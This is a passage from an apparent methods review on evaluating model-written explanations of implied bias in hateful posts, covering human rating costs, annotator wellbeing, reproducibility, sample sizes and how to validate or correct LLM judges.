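|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 112,920 | 9,600 |
| Hours at 30 seconds each | 941 | 80 |
| Wages at $12 an hour | $11,292 | $960 |
| Same, at 10 seconds each | $3,764 | $320 |
| Same, at 60 seconds each | $22,584 | $1,920 |
| Experts at $50 an hour, 30 seconds each | $47,050 | $4,000 |
| $12 an hour, all eight outputs shown with the post | $4,705 | $400 |

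The last row assumes that a rater spends 20 seconds on the post and 10 on each output, for a total of 100 seconds instead of 240. With this layout, raters also read each hateful post once instead of eight times. The team can save more by paying for only one set of judgements when several systems write the same sentence, as three did for the rainbow joke.

Sampling saves the most, although the right sample size depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. The full evaluation would be unusually expensive for the field. For *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for human evaluations to repeat and excluded any they estimated had cost more than $2,000. This limit ruled out only six papers, while 116 passed it and the other early checks.

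Most researchers collect far fewer ratings. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent papers in which people judged generated text. Among papers that gave the figures, the medians were 170 items and three raters. For implied statements, a study of that size would take just over four hours of work and cost $51 in wages.

### What the wage bill leaves out

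Published costs are scarce, since only 29% of the papers in that review mention payment. *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a paper on detecting whom online texts support or attack, is one exception. Its researchers hired four part-time workers through a staffing agency for eight weeks, each working roughly 20 hours a week at $15 an hour. That comes to about 640 hours and $9,600, not counting the agency's fee or the time researchers spent discussing difficult cases with the workers. Because the texts could be toxic, the researchers also needed separate ethics approvals for the annotation.

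Mei and colleagues spent three weeks training three contributors to record what research papers reported. The contributors annotated ten papers, discussed their mistakes one to one, then annotated five more. On those five, they matched the lead authors on 81% of yes/no questions, but on only 53% of questions that allowed several answers. Rating implied statements should require less training, because a joke is much quicker to read than a research paper, but ElSherief and colleagues' assistants still needed seven practice batches.

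Resolving disagreements takes more time. If two raters agree 76% of the time on a yes/no question, as SBIC workers did about offensiveness, a panel of three will split on about 36% of outputs. The 400-post sample has 3,200 outputs, so a fourth person would have to settle about 1,150 of them. At a minute each, this would take 19 hours, nearly a quarter as long as the rating. A majority vote avoids this extra work, but it can hide a badly worded question.

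### What studies of moderators find

There is little direct evidence about people who rate hateful text for research. *Locating Risk* (2025) lists effects that studies have documented in people who label, moderate or produce harmful content, including burnout, post-traumatic stress disorder, shifts in belief and secondary trauma (distress from exposure to other people's suffering). It describes these risks as underexplored compared with the financial ones.

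Most of the figures on harm come from commercial content moderators. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. On a standard questionnaire, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and on another, 28.8% had low wellbeing. Earlier anonymous surveys had found moderate to severe distress in 34.6%, but distressed moderators may have been more likely to answer them. That is less of a concern in this survey because 80% responded.

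Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored almost the same as those who saw it less often. Daily exposure may be especially harmful, but the survey asked how often moderators saw content that *they* found distressing, so people who were already struggling may have reported more of it. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved, so moderation isn't worse than every alternative.

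These results apply only loosely to raters of implied statements. The moderators did this work as a job, and about a third of them saw child sexual abuse material. Three raters sharing the 400-post sample would each read text for about 27 hours. However, a larger share of what they read could be offensive, because much of SBIC is offensive and accurate outputs repeat the insults.

Some annotators may also bear more of the strain than others. Members of the target group may notice things other annotators miss, but including them on a panel means asking them to read insults about themselves. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a content-labelling job and pointed out that queer annotators in hostile regions can't explain their distress without risking their safety. A counselling service is of limited use to someone in that position. Among the moderators Spence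 and DeMarco surveyed, those who worried about the confidentiality of their wellbeing service were also more distressed, though the survey can't show which came first.

### Which protections have researchers tested?

Sap and colleagues protected SBIC's annotators by limiting how many posts each could annotate in a day, paying them $7 to $12 an hour, and directing them to the Crisis Text Line, a counselling service. They describe the pay as above minimum wage, although $7 is slightly below the US federal minimum of $7.25. Annotators for *STEMTOX* (2025), a paper on toxic memes, received 50 items and had a 15-minute wellbeing session each day. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends similar limits, a clear way to opt out, and sharing the worst material across a team.

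These measures are sensible, but none of the three papers gives evidence that they reduce harm. They also lengthen the work. At 50 posts a day, each rater would need eight working days for the 400-post sample and 94 for the whole test set. If daily exposure is the problem, one or two sessions a week may be better than a short one every day.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) also tested softening the text as a protection in *HateBuffer*. They had 80 people moderate 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the comments unchanged, a second saw them with the target group covered, and a third saw milder paraphrases of the offensive phrases. A fourth group saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words. Participants who saw altered comments rated the hate as less severe, and all four groups were about 75% to 80% accurate. But the groups did not differ in fatigue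 or negative emotion afterwards.

The experiment could easily have missed a benefit. With 20 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, at least about 0.9 standard deviations. An hour's work may also be too short to cause the strain that builds up over months. In interviews, participants described the tool as a useful buffer.

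Even if softening posts helps moderators, it would interfere with rating implied statements. A rater can't check whether an output names the right group if the post's target is covered, and a milder paraphrase may change what the post implies. The lower severity ratings show that softening affected people's judgement as well as their comfort.

Methods that make moderating images and video less distressing may not work for text. Park and colleagues cite studies in which blurring or removing colour from images improved moderators' emotional responses without reducing their accuracy. Pleasant videos during breaks also helped people labelling footage of car accidents. But another team found no benefit from showing cute and relaxing images to people moderating racist and sexist text.

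In the longest study, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) tracked 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that also employs the researchers. The moderators had paid time to attend a training programme on coping with stress. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 21.1 in their first three months and 21.2 after about 14 months. Burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly.

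The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the training prevented a rise in stress or whether stress would have stayed level anyway. Only 131 of the 311 moderators took the last survey. Their stress had averaged 20.2 at the start, which means the other 180 had averaged about 21.8. Some of the more stressed moderators may have left, although others joined too late to take a third survey.

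### Sridhar and Yang's case against human evaluation

Sridhar and Yang justified using only automatic metrics by the shortness of the outputs, precedent and the wish to spare annotators.

The first reason is partly valid, because a short sentence leaves little to judge in style or organisation. But its accuracy still matters, because an implied statement usually makes only one claim, whereas a long summary can contain a wrong sentence and remain mostly right. Short outputs also cost the least for people to rate.

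The precedent set by Sap and colleagues supports using metrics, but not relying on them alone, since they also checked some outputs by hand. Relying on metrics alone may become more tempting as human evaluation becomes less common. Based on counts published by Mei and colleagues, 66% of papers on generating longer texts at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, included human evaluation in 2023, but only 44% did in 2025.

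Sparing annotators is the best of the three reasons for leaving out manual evaluation, and how much it matters depends on how much exposure the evaluation would add. Three workers annotated each of the 44,671 posts in SBIC, for a total of about 134,000 readings. If three raters saw each of 400 posts once, together with all eight outputs, they would add 1,200 readings, or less than 1%. Leaving out the evaluation can also shift the harm to someone else, such as a moderator who has to work with inaccurate explanations. LLM judges might eventually spare the raters, but those Alali and colleagues tested agreed so weakly with experts that people would still have to check them.

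Sridhar and Yang judged 1,200 outputs themselves in their error analysis, which would take ten hours at 30 seconds each. Having three outside raters judge the same outputs would have cost about $360. Those raters would have had no stake in which system won, and their disagreements would have shown which cases were doubtful.

They list the omission as a limitation and suggest that future work include some human evaluation while reducing the risks. Their concern for annotators is a good reason to run a small evaluation with careful protections, but a weaker reason to run none.

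### Why human evaluations are hard to repeat

A team that pays for ratings also needs some evidence that other raters would reach the same conclusion. Researchers seldom check this, and they often can't. Belz and colleagues estimated in their 2023 review that only 5% of human evaluations in language processing could be repeated from public information, or about 20% with the original researchers' help. They could establish what instructions or worked examples the raters received for only three of 26 randomly sampled experiments.

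Reporting has not improved enough since then. About half of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed include the rating guidelines, and 65% omit where the researchers recruited raters. Even a detailed report may not match what happened. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz report flaws in every experiment they selected to repeat, including loading the wrong system's outputs and excluding participants without a rule set in advance.

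When researchers manage to repeat an evaluation, the results vary widely. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight repeats of six evaluations. They measure how much the scores changed using the coefficient of variation, roughly the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. They call values up to about 10 good and those above about 30 poor.

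| What raters judged | Raters in each repeat | Possible answers | Variation | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | best, worst or neither | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase is closer in meaning | 120 | one of two | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 1 to 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning | 6 | 0 to 100 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
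| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | first or second | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Factual errors in definitions | 2 | yes or no | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

The two evaluations of meaning are the closest to judging whether an output matches a reference. When raters chose the closer of two paraphrases, the ranking was the same three times. When they scored from 0 to 100, the system that came first in the original evaluation came last in the repeat. Offering only two options and using 120 raters probably both made the first ranking more repeatable, but these studies can't separate the effects. Of 26 evaluations from 2023 to 2025, nine had a variation below 11, and seven of those offered at most three answers. Larger panels also tended to give more repeatable results, although one evaluation with three raters and a three-point scale did very well.

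One unusual rater can change the result of a small panel. In the original study of definitions, both raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' outputs. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between systems almost disappeared. Belz and colleagues then gave the task to language models, whose ratings agreed with the original ranking. They take this as a sign that the original was closer to the truth, but models can share errors, so more human raters would be better evidence.

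Rater pools also change over time, for example as crowd workers start using language models. Even careful raters may use a scale differently. In the readability study, the new raters scored all three systems lower by 0.6 to 0.9 points out of 5 but ranked them in the same order.

Such shifts make it risky to compare a new model's ratings with published ones. Adding a ninth system to the 400-post sample would take 10 hours and cost $120 at the original rates, but its raters would be different people from those who scored the first eight. Having the new raters judge all nine systems would take 90 hours and cost $1,080. A cheaper compromise is to have them judge only the new system and the best old one, for $240.

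## When manual annotation is needed

The case for having people judge generated statements has three premises:

1. Whether a statement expresses the bias in a post depends on how people understand the post. Human judgement is therefore the standard that an automatic score has to meet.
2. A score that agrees with people in one setting may disagree with them in another. Agreement can change with the task, the kind of system that wrote the output, and the level at which the evaluator uses the score (a single output or a system's average).
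3. An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether they agree with people in the new setting.

An automatic score can replace human annotators only where someone has shown that it agrees with them on this task, for this kind of system, and at the level at which the result will be used. Otherwise, people need to judge at least a sample of the generated statements.

The tests of judges on counterspeech support the second and third premises. The judges agreed with people less about single replies than about whole systems, and agreement between two judges didn't show whether either agreed with experts. The first premise is the easiest to dispute.

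### Are human ratings reliable enough to be the standard?

Crowd workers barely agreed with one another about explanations of hateful tweets, and repeating a human evaluation has sometimes ranked the best system last. A program at least gives the same answer every time, so a critic can object to requiring it to match such noisy human judgments.

Whether manual annotation is needed depends on the kind of errors that raters and automatic judges make. Suppose raters mislabel 10% of outputs at random, whichever system wrote them. A system that is right 70% of the time will score 66%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 74%. The random errors shrink the gap from ten points to eight, but they can't reverse the order in a large sample. An automatic judge can reverse it even with fewer errors, if those errors favour the weaker system.

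Noisy human labels could make a judge seem to make systematic mistakes when it doesn't. Stolwijk and colleagues reject this explanation for their YouTube comments, arguing that F1 scores already include the noise in the human labels, yet higher scores went with larger errors. They also found a similar pattern for an easier question, whether a comment was conservative. Their argument isn't conclusive, because random mistakes in the human labels would also weaken any real link between satire and rational comments, but noise alone doesn't explain the errors that the models shared.

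The objection holds when people hardly agree. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated a model that labels items at random and tested whether it could replace one of three human raters. It never passed when the raters' Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. When alpha was below 0.05, it passed in 62% to 92% of runs, because the people were almost guessing too. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before running the test. The research assistants, at 0.35, would have met that threshold, but the crowd workers who rated hate explanations, at 0.14, would not. When alpha is below 0.2, the remedy is a clearer question or better-trained raters. Switching to a program would only hide the problem, since there would be no reliable human ratings to check it against.

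### A judge that looked accurate on images

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the systems it is judging. The researchers adapted the ambiguous passages that Jin and colleagues used for stories. In one passage, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi, and one of them is struggling with the app. The researchers gave 140 such passages, half in English and half in Korean, to four proprietary image generators and two open ones. They asked for a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic of each, which produced about 2,400 images.

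In Park and colleagues' study, four authors labelled each image as biased, counter-biased or neutral, depending on who had which role. They also tried Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as an automatic judge. It matched the human labels on 92.7% of the open models' images but only 69.5% of the proprietary models'. Park and colleagues considered the second figure too low, so they used the manual labels for their main results.

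The first figure is weak evidence that Gemini could recognise bias. People labelled 93.6% of the open models' images as neutral, mostly because these models failed to depict the details in the passage, so a judge that always answered "neutral" would have done slightly better than Gemini. On the proprietary models' images, always answering "neutral" would have been right only about 39% of the time, so Gemini's 69.5% is better evidence. A team that had validated Gemini only on the open models' images would have learned almost nothing about whether it could recognise bias, and might have trusted it on the proprietary models' images.

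The judge's errors could also have distorted the main finding, that the proprietary models' output was biased in 25.9% of photos and that this rate was 9.6 percentage points higher in storyboards and 18.2 points higher in comics. Averaged over the four models and two languages, the judge was right on 67% of photos, 66% of storyboards and 76% of comics. The paper doesn't give the direction of the errors, so we can't tell whether automatic labels would have exaggerated the differences or hidden them.

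The manual labels also have weaknesses. Only one author labelled each image, so nobody corrected individual mistakes, and the authors knew what they were studying. They justify this with a pilot on 390 images, in which Cohen's kappa was 0.98. This agreement is far higher than any reported for implied statements, probably because the passage had already narrowed the question to which of two people had a certain role. The accuracy figures apply to images and may not carry over to text.

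### Situations that call for people

**A new task, language or target group.** Existing metrics often agree poorly with people on tasks they weren't designed for. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 48 published metrics, or only the 19 that need no reference text when a task had none. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On three newer tasks (product descriptions, code completion and travel plans), the best existing metric reached only 0.07 to 0.19. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.19 means the metric orders about 60% of pairs as people do, compared with 50% for guessing.

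The language of the prompt can affect a judge's accuracy in ways that are hard to predict. For photos by one of OpenAI's image generators, the judge in the image study was right 53% of the time with English prompts and 77% with Korean ones. With a new target group, the judge may not recognise the stereotypes people hold about it. A judge that recognises a familiar American stereotype may miss one about a minority in another country. Annotators who don't live there may miss it too.

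Manual annotation is needed when a comparison includes a new kind of model. A metric's agreement with human labels on fine-tuned models that follow the references' template doesn't show that it will agree on a prompted chatbot's output. The labelled sample therefore has to include output from every kind of system being compared. *DyMT-ESB* checked its judge on 25 conversations from several of the paper's six models. Even an equal split across all six would have given about four conversations per model, too few to tell whether the judge scored one model more harshly.

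Manual annotation is needed to compare systems with similar scores. Suppose two systems are each correct on about 60% of posts, and a judge wrongly accepts 30% of one system's mistakes and 40% of the other's. The second system will appear four points better. An evaluator who hasn't measured the judge's errors for each system should therefore not interpret a gap of a few points, however many outputs the judge has scored.

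An automatic judge that is right 85% of the time is wrong about roughly one output in seven. These errors may matter little in an average, but a person should read the text when a claim is about a single output, as when a researcher prints an example as proof of a model's bias or a platform tells a user what a post implies. A platform with too many posts for this can have people check a random sample to estimate the error rate and decide whether it is acceptable.

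Several people need to read a post when readers disagree about what it implies, because a judge that returns one label can't show how their answers vary.

Even a team that plans to automate all of its evaluation needs human labels to validate the automatic judge, both at the start and whenever it changes the judge, its prompt or the systems being judged.

### Where an automatic score is enough

During development, a team mostly wants to know whether a change to the model broke something. The versions before and after the change share their training data and output format, so the score's errors are likely to be similar for both. If the score raises a false alarm, the team only loses the time it takes to read some outputs. BLEU can detect when a model has started to write blanks or stopped following the template, but it may miss a change that makes the model confuse "more" with "less".

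Ryan and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a score suits this purpose. They had a language model deliberately make outputs worse and measured how often the score fell. They also made harmless changes, such as replacing words with synonyms, and measured how much the score moved. For implied statements, a team could swap the target group, insert "not", or replace a specific stereotype with a generic one. If the score doesn't fall after these changes, the team can't use it to detect such errors.

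A small number of human ratings can also produce a better score for development. The AutoMetrics system has a language model write possible criteria for the task, adds published metrics that look relevant, and uses regression to find the weighted combination that best predicts people's ratings. It needs about 80 ratings. With Qwen3 32B as the judge, its tau was between 0.15 and 0.38 on the three newer tasks, higher than every alternative tested. With GPT-4o-mini, its tau on travel plans was −0.03, no better than chance. Even at a tau of 0.38, the score orders only about 69% of pairs correctly. That isn't enough to settle which of two good systems is better, but it can be enough to guide development. Ryan and colleagues found that optimising a system against such a score worked as well as optimising it against a reward that a program could verify.

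A program can check some properties without people or a judge, such as how many outputs are blank or whether a statement follows the template. It can also choose outputs for people to read, such as those on which two judges disagree, but the team can't treat that selection as a random sample.

### How many outputs people need to judge

If people accept a share p of n randomly chosen outputs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

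1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Outputs judged | Margin if 70% are correct |
|---|---|
| 17 | 22 points |
| 100 | 9.0 points |
| 200 | 6.4 points |
| 400 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points |

In *Tox-BART*, people rated 17 posts. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points for a system that is right half the time, so the ratings can reveal a severe failure but little else. Halving the margin requires four times as many outputs.

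Comparing two systems takes more outputs than measuring one, because both estimates are uncertain. A team needs about 1,250 outputs per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75%, if each system gets different posts.

The team needs far fewer posts if both systems explain the same ones, because posts on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference between them. If the better system alone is right on 10% of posts and the other alone is right on 5%, about 470 posts are enough. With 400 posts, the team could expect to detect a gap of about 5.4 percentage points. This is another reason to show raters every system's output for a post together, which also saves time and reduces their exposure to the posts.

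Few published comparisons meet this standard. In Sridhar and Yang's check of 200 posts, MixGen had 137 accurate outputs and the next best system had 130, a gap of 3.5 percentage points. If the two sets of outputs were independent, the margin of error on that gap would be about nine points. Because both systems were judged on the same posts, the margin is probably smaller, but calculating it requires the number of posts on which their accuracy differed, which the published totals don't include.

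Adding raters per output doesn't make up for having few outputs. Suppose a team can pay for 1,200 judgements, 70% of the answers are "yes", and chance-corrected agreement is 0.5. The margin of error for the share of "yes" answers is about 3.7 percentage points if three people judge each of 400 outputs, and about 2.6 if one person judges each of 1,200. But with only one rater per output, the team can't measure agreement or outvote a careless rater. A reasonable compromise is to have three people judge the first 100 or 200 outputs and use single raters for the rest only if agreement is high, much as Park and colleagues did.

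### Correcting a judge's scores with a small human sample

Human annotators can improve an automatic score by labelling only a random sample of the outputs. If the automatic judge has labelled the same sample, the evaluator can estimate the judge's errors and correct its average for the whole set.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two error rates for this. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. The corrected share of correct outputs is

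(share accepted by the judge + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model has written a statement for each of the 4,705 posts in the SBIC test set. People label a random 200 of them, with these invented results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say correct | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| People say wrong | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The judge accepts 108 of 120 correct outputs, a sensitivity of 0.90, and rejects 56 of 80 wrong ones, a specificity of 0.70. If it accepts 68% of the remaining outputs, the corrected estimate is (0.68 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or about 63%. By this estimate, the judge's figure is about five points too high, because it accepts 30% of wrong outputs.

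Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes a simpler correction. It takes the difference between the judge's average and the human average in the sample, then subtracts it from the judge's average for the large set. In the sample, the judge accepted 66% and people accepted 60%, a difference of 6 percentage points. The judge accepted 68% of the large set, so the corrected estimate is 62%.

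| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 68% | 1.4 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 60% | 6.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 63% | 8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 62% | 6.0 points |

The judge's narrow margin of error is misleading because it reflects only chance in which outputs were sampled and doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with the same two error rates, 95% intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except where the two kinds of error canceled out. Their corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

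The correction based on sensitivity and specificity has a wider margin than the human labels alone, so in this example the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. This is common. Lee and colleagues show that when half the outputs are correct and the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity, the judge has to be right at least 85% of the time before this correction beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, met that condition, though one did on an easier benchmark. Prediction-powered inference helps in this example, but only about as much as another 60 human labels would.

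The method with the wider margin has an advantage when the labelled sample comes from an earlier evaluation. Suppose the team reuses the 200 labels for a new model that is right 80% of the time, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge accepts 78% of the new outputs (90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones). The first method gives the correct estimate, (0.78 − 0.30)/0.60, or 80%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the six-point average error from the earlier evaluation and gives 72%, which is too low because the judge's average error depends on how many outputs are wrong.

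Both methods fail if the judge's error rates change. If the new model's mistakes are more persuasive and the judge accepts half of them, it will accept 82% of outputs, and the first method will give 87%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies changes in error rates between models as the main risk of using one labelled sample for all of them, and notes that small samples can also make corrected estimates unstable. Labelling a fresh sample from each system is safer.

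These corrections also treat the human labels as correct, so they carry over any mistakes the raters share. Because they correct only averages, the evaluator still doesn't know which accepted statements are wrong.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

A judge doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, since human annotators aren't perfect either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the evaluator then takes these steps:

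1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, see whether that person or the judge agrees better with the remaining annotators.
2. Test whether the judge does at least as well as that person, minus a margin that allows for its lower cost. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
3. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

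The margin can decide the result. Suppose that, compared with the annotator who was left out, the judge agrees better with the other annotators on 15 of 100 outputs, worse on 20, and equally well on 65. The annotator is ahead by five percentage points, with a standard error of about six. The judge passes with the 20-point margin for experts, because a true deficit that large is very unlikely, but fails with the 10-point margin for crowd workers, because a deficit of ten points is still plausible. The test is therefore most lenient when the annotators are experts. This makes sense as a way to account for costs, but a reader could easily mistake a pass for evidence that the judge is as good as an expert.

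Whether a model passes also depends on the prompt and the question. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, none passed on ratings of summaries, but two did when the prompt included four examples. On a dataset about emotional support for queer young people, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine qualities. For implied statements, a judge might pass on whether an output names the right group but fail on whether it captures the main point, so each question on the rating form needs its own test.

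The choice of annotators also affects whether a judge passes. If they disagree strongly, the judge usually fails, because it is hard to tell who agrees better with an inconsistent group. But a judge can also pass because the annotators are poor, so a researcher could deliberately choose poor ones to get a pass. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how much they agreed.

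Their test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. The AltRA-Test of Omar and colleagues removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. By default, the judge passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) reliably rises by no more than 10%. For example, if alpha among people is 0.50, it can fall no lower than 0.45 with the judge's labels included.

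Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with step-by-step prompts, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. No model passed on one hate speech dataset with step-by-step prompts, although people agreed with each other fairly well (alpha of 0.53). Some of the same models passed on a dataset of abuse directed at chatbots. A model's success on one kind of offensive text is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

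About 100 items were often enough, but yes/no questions need more. In simulations with 200 items, judges that were truly better than the human raters passed at least 98% of the time when there were four or more possible answers, but only 82% of the time when there were two.

A model can pass overall and still fail for some groups of raters. On the chatbot conversations in DICES, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When the researchers required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latine raters. The two tests can also give different results. On the same dataset, nine of eleven models passed the older test and four passed the newer one. Across all the datasets where both tests apply, their results matched in 68 of 94 cases.

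Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge and the annotators share. Both also measure agreement over a mixed set of items, so a judge could pass and still favour one of the systems in a comparison.
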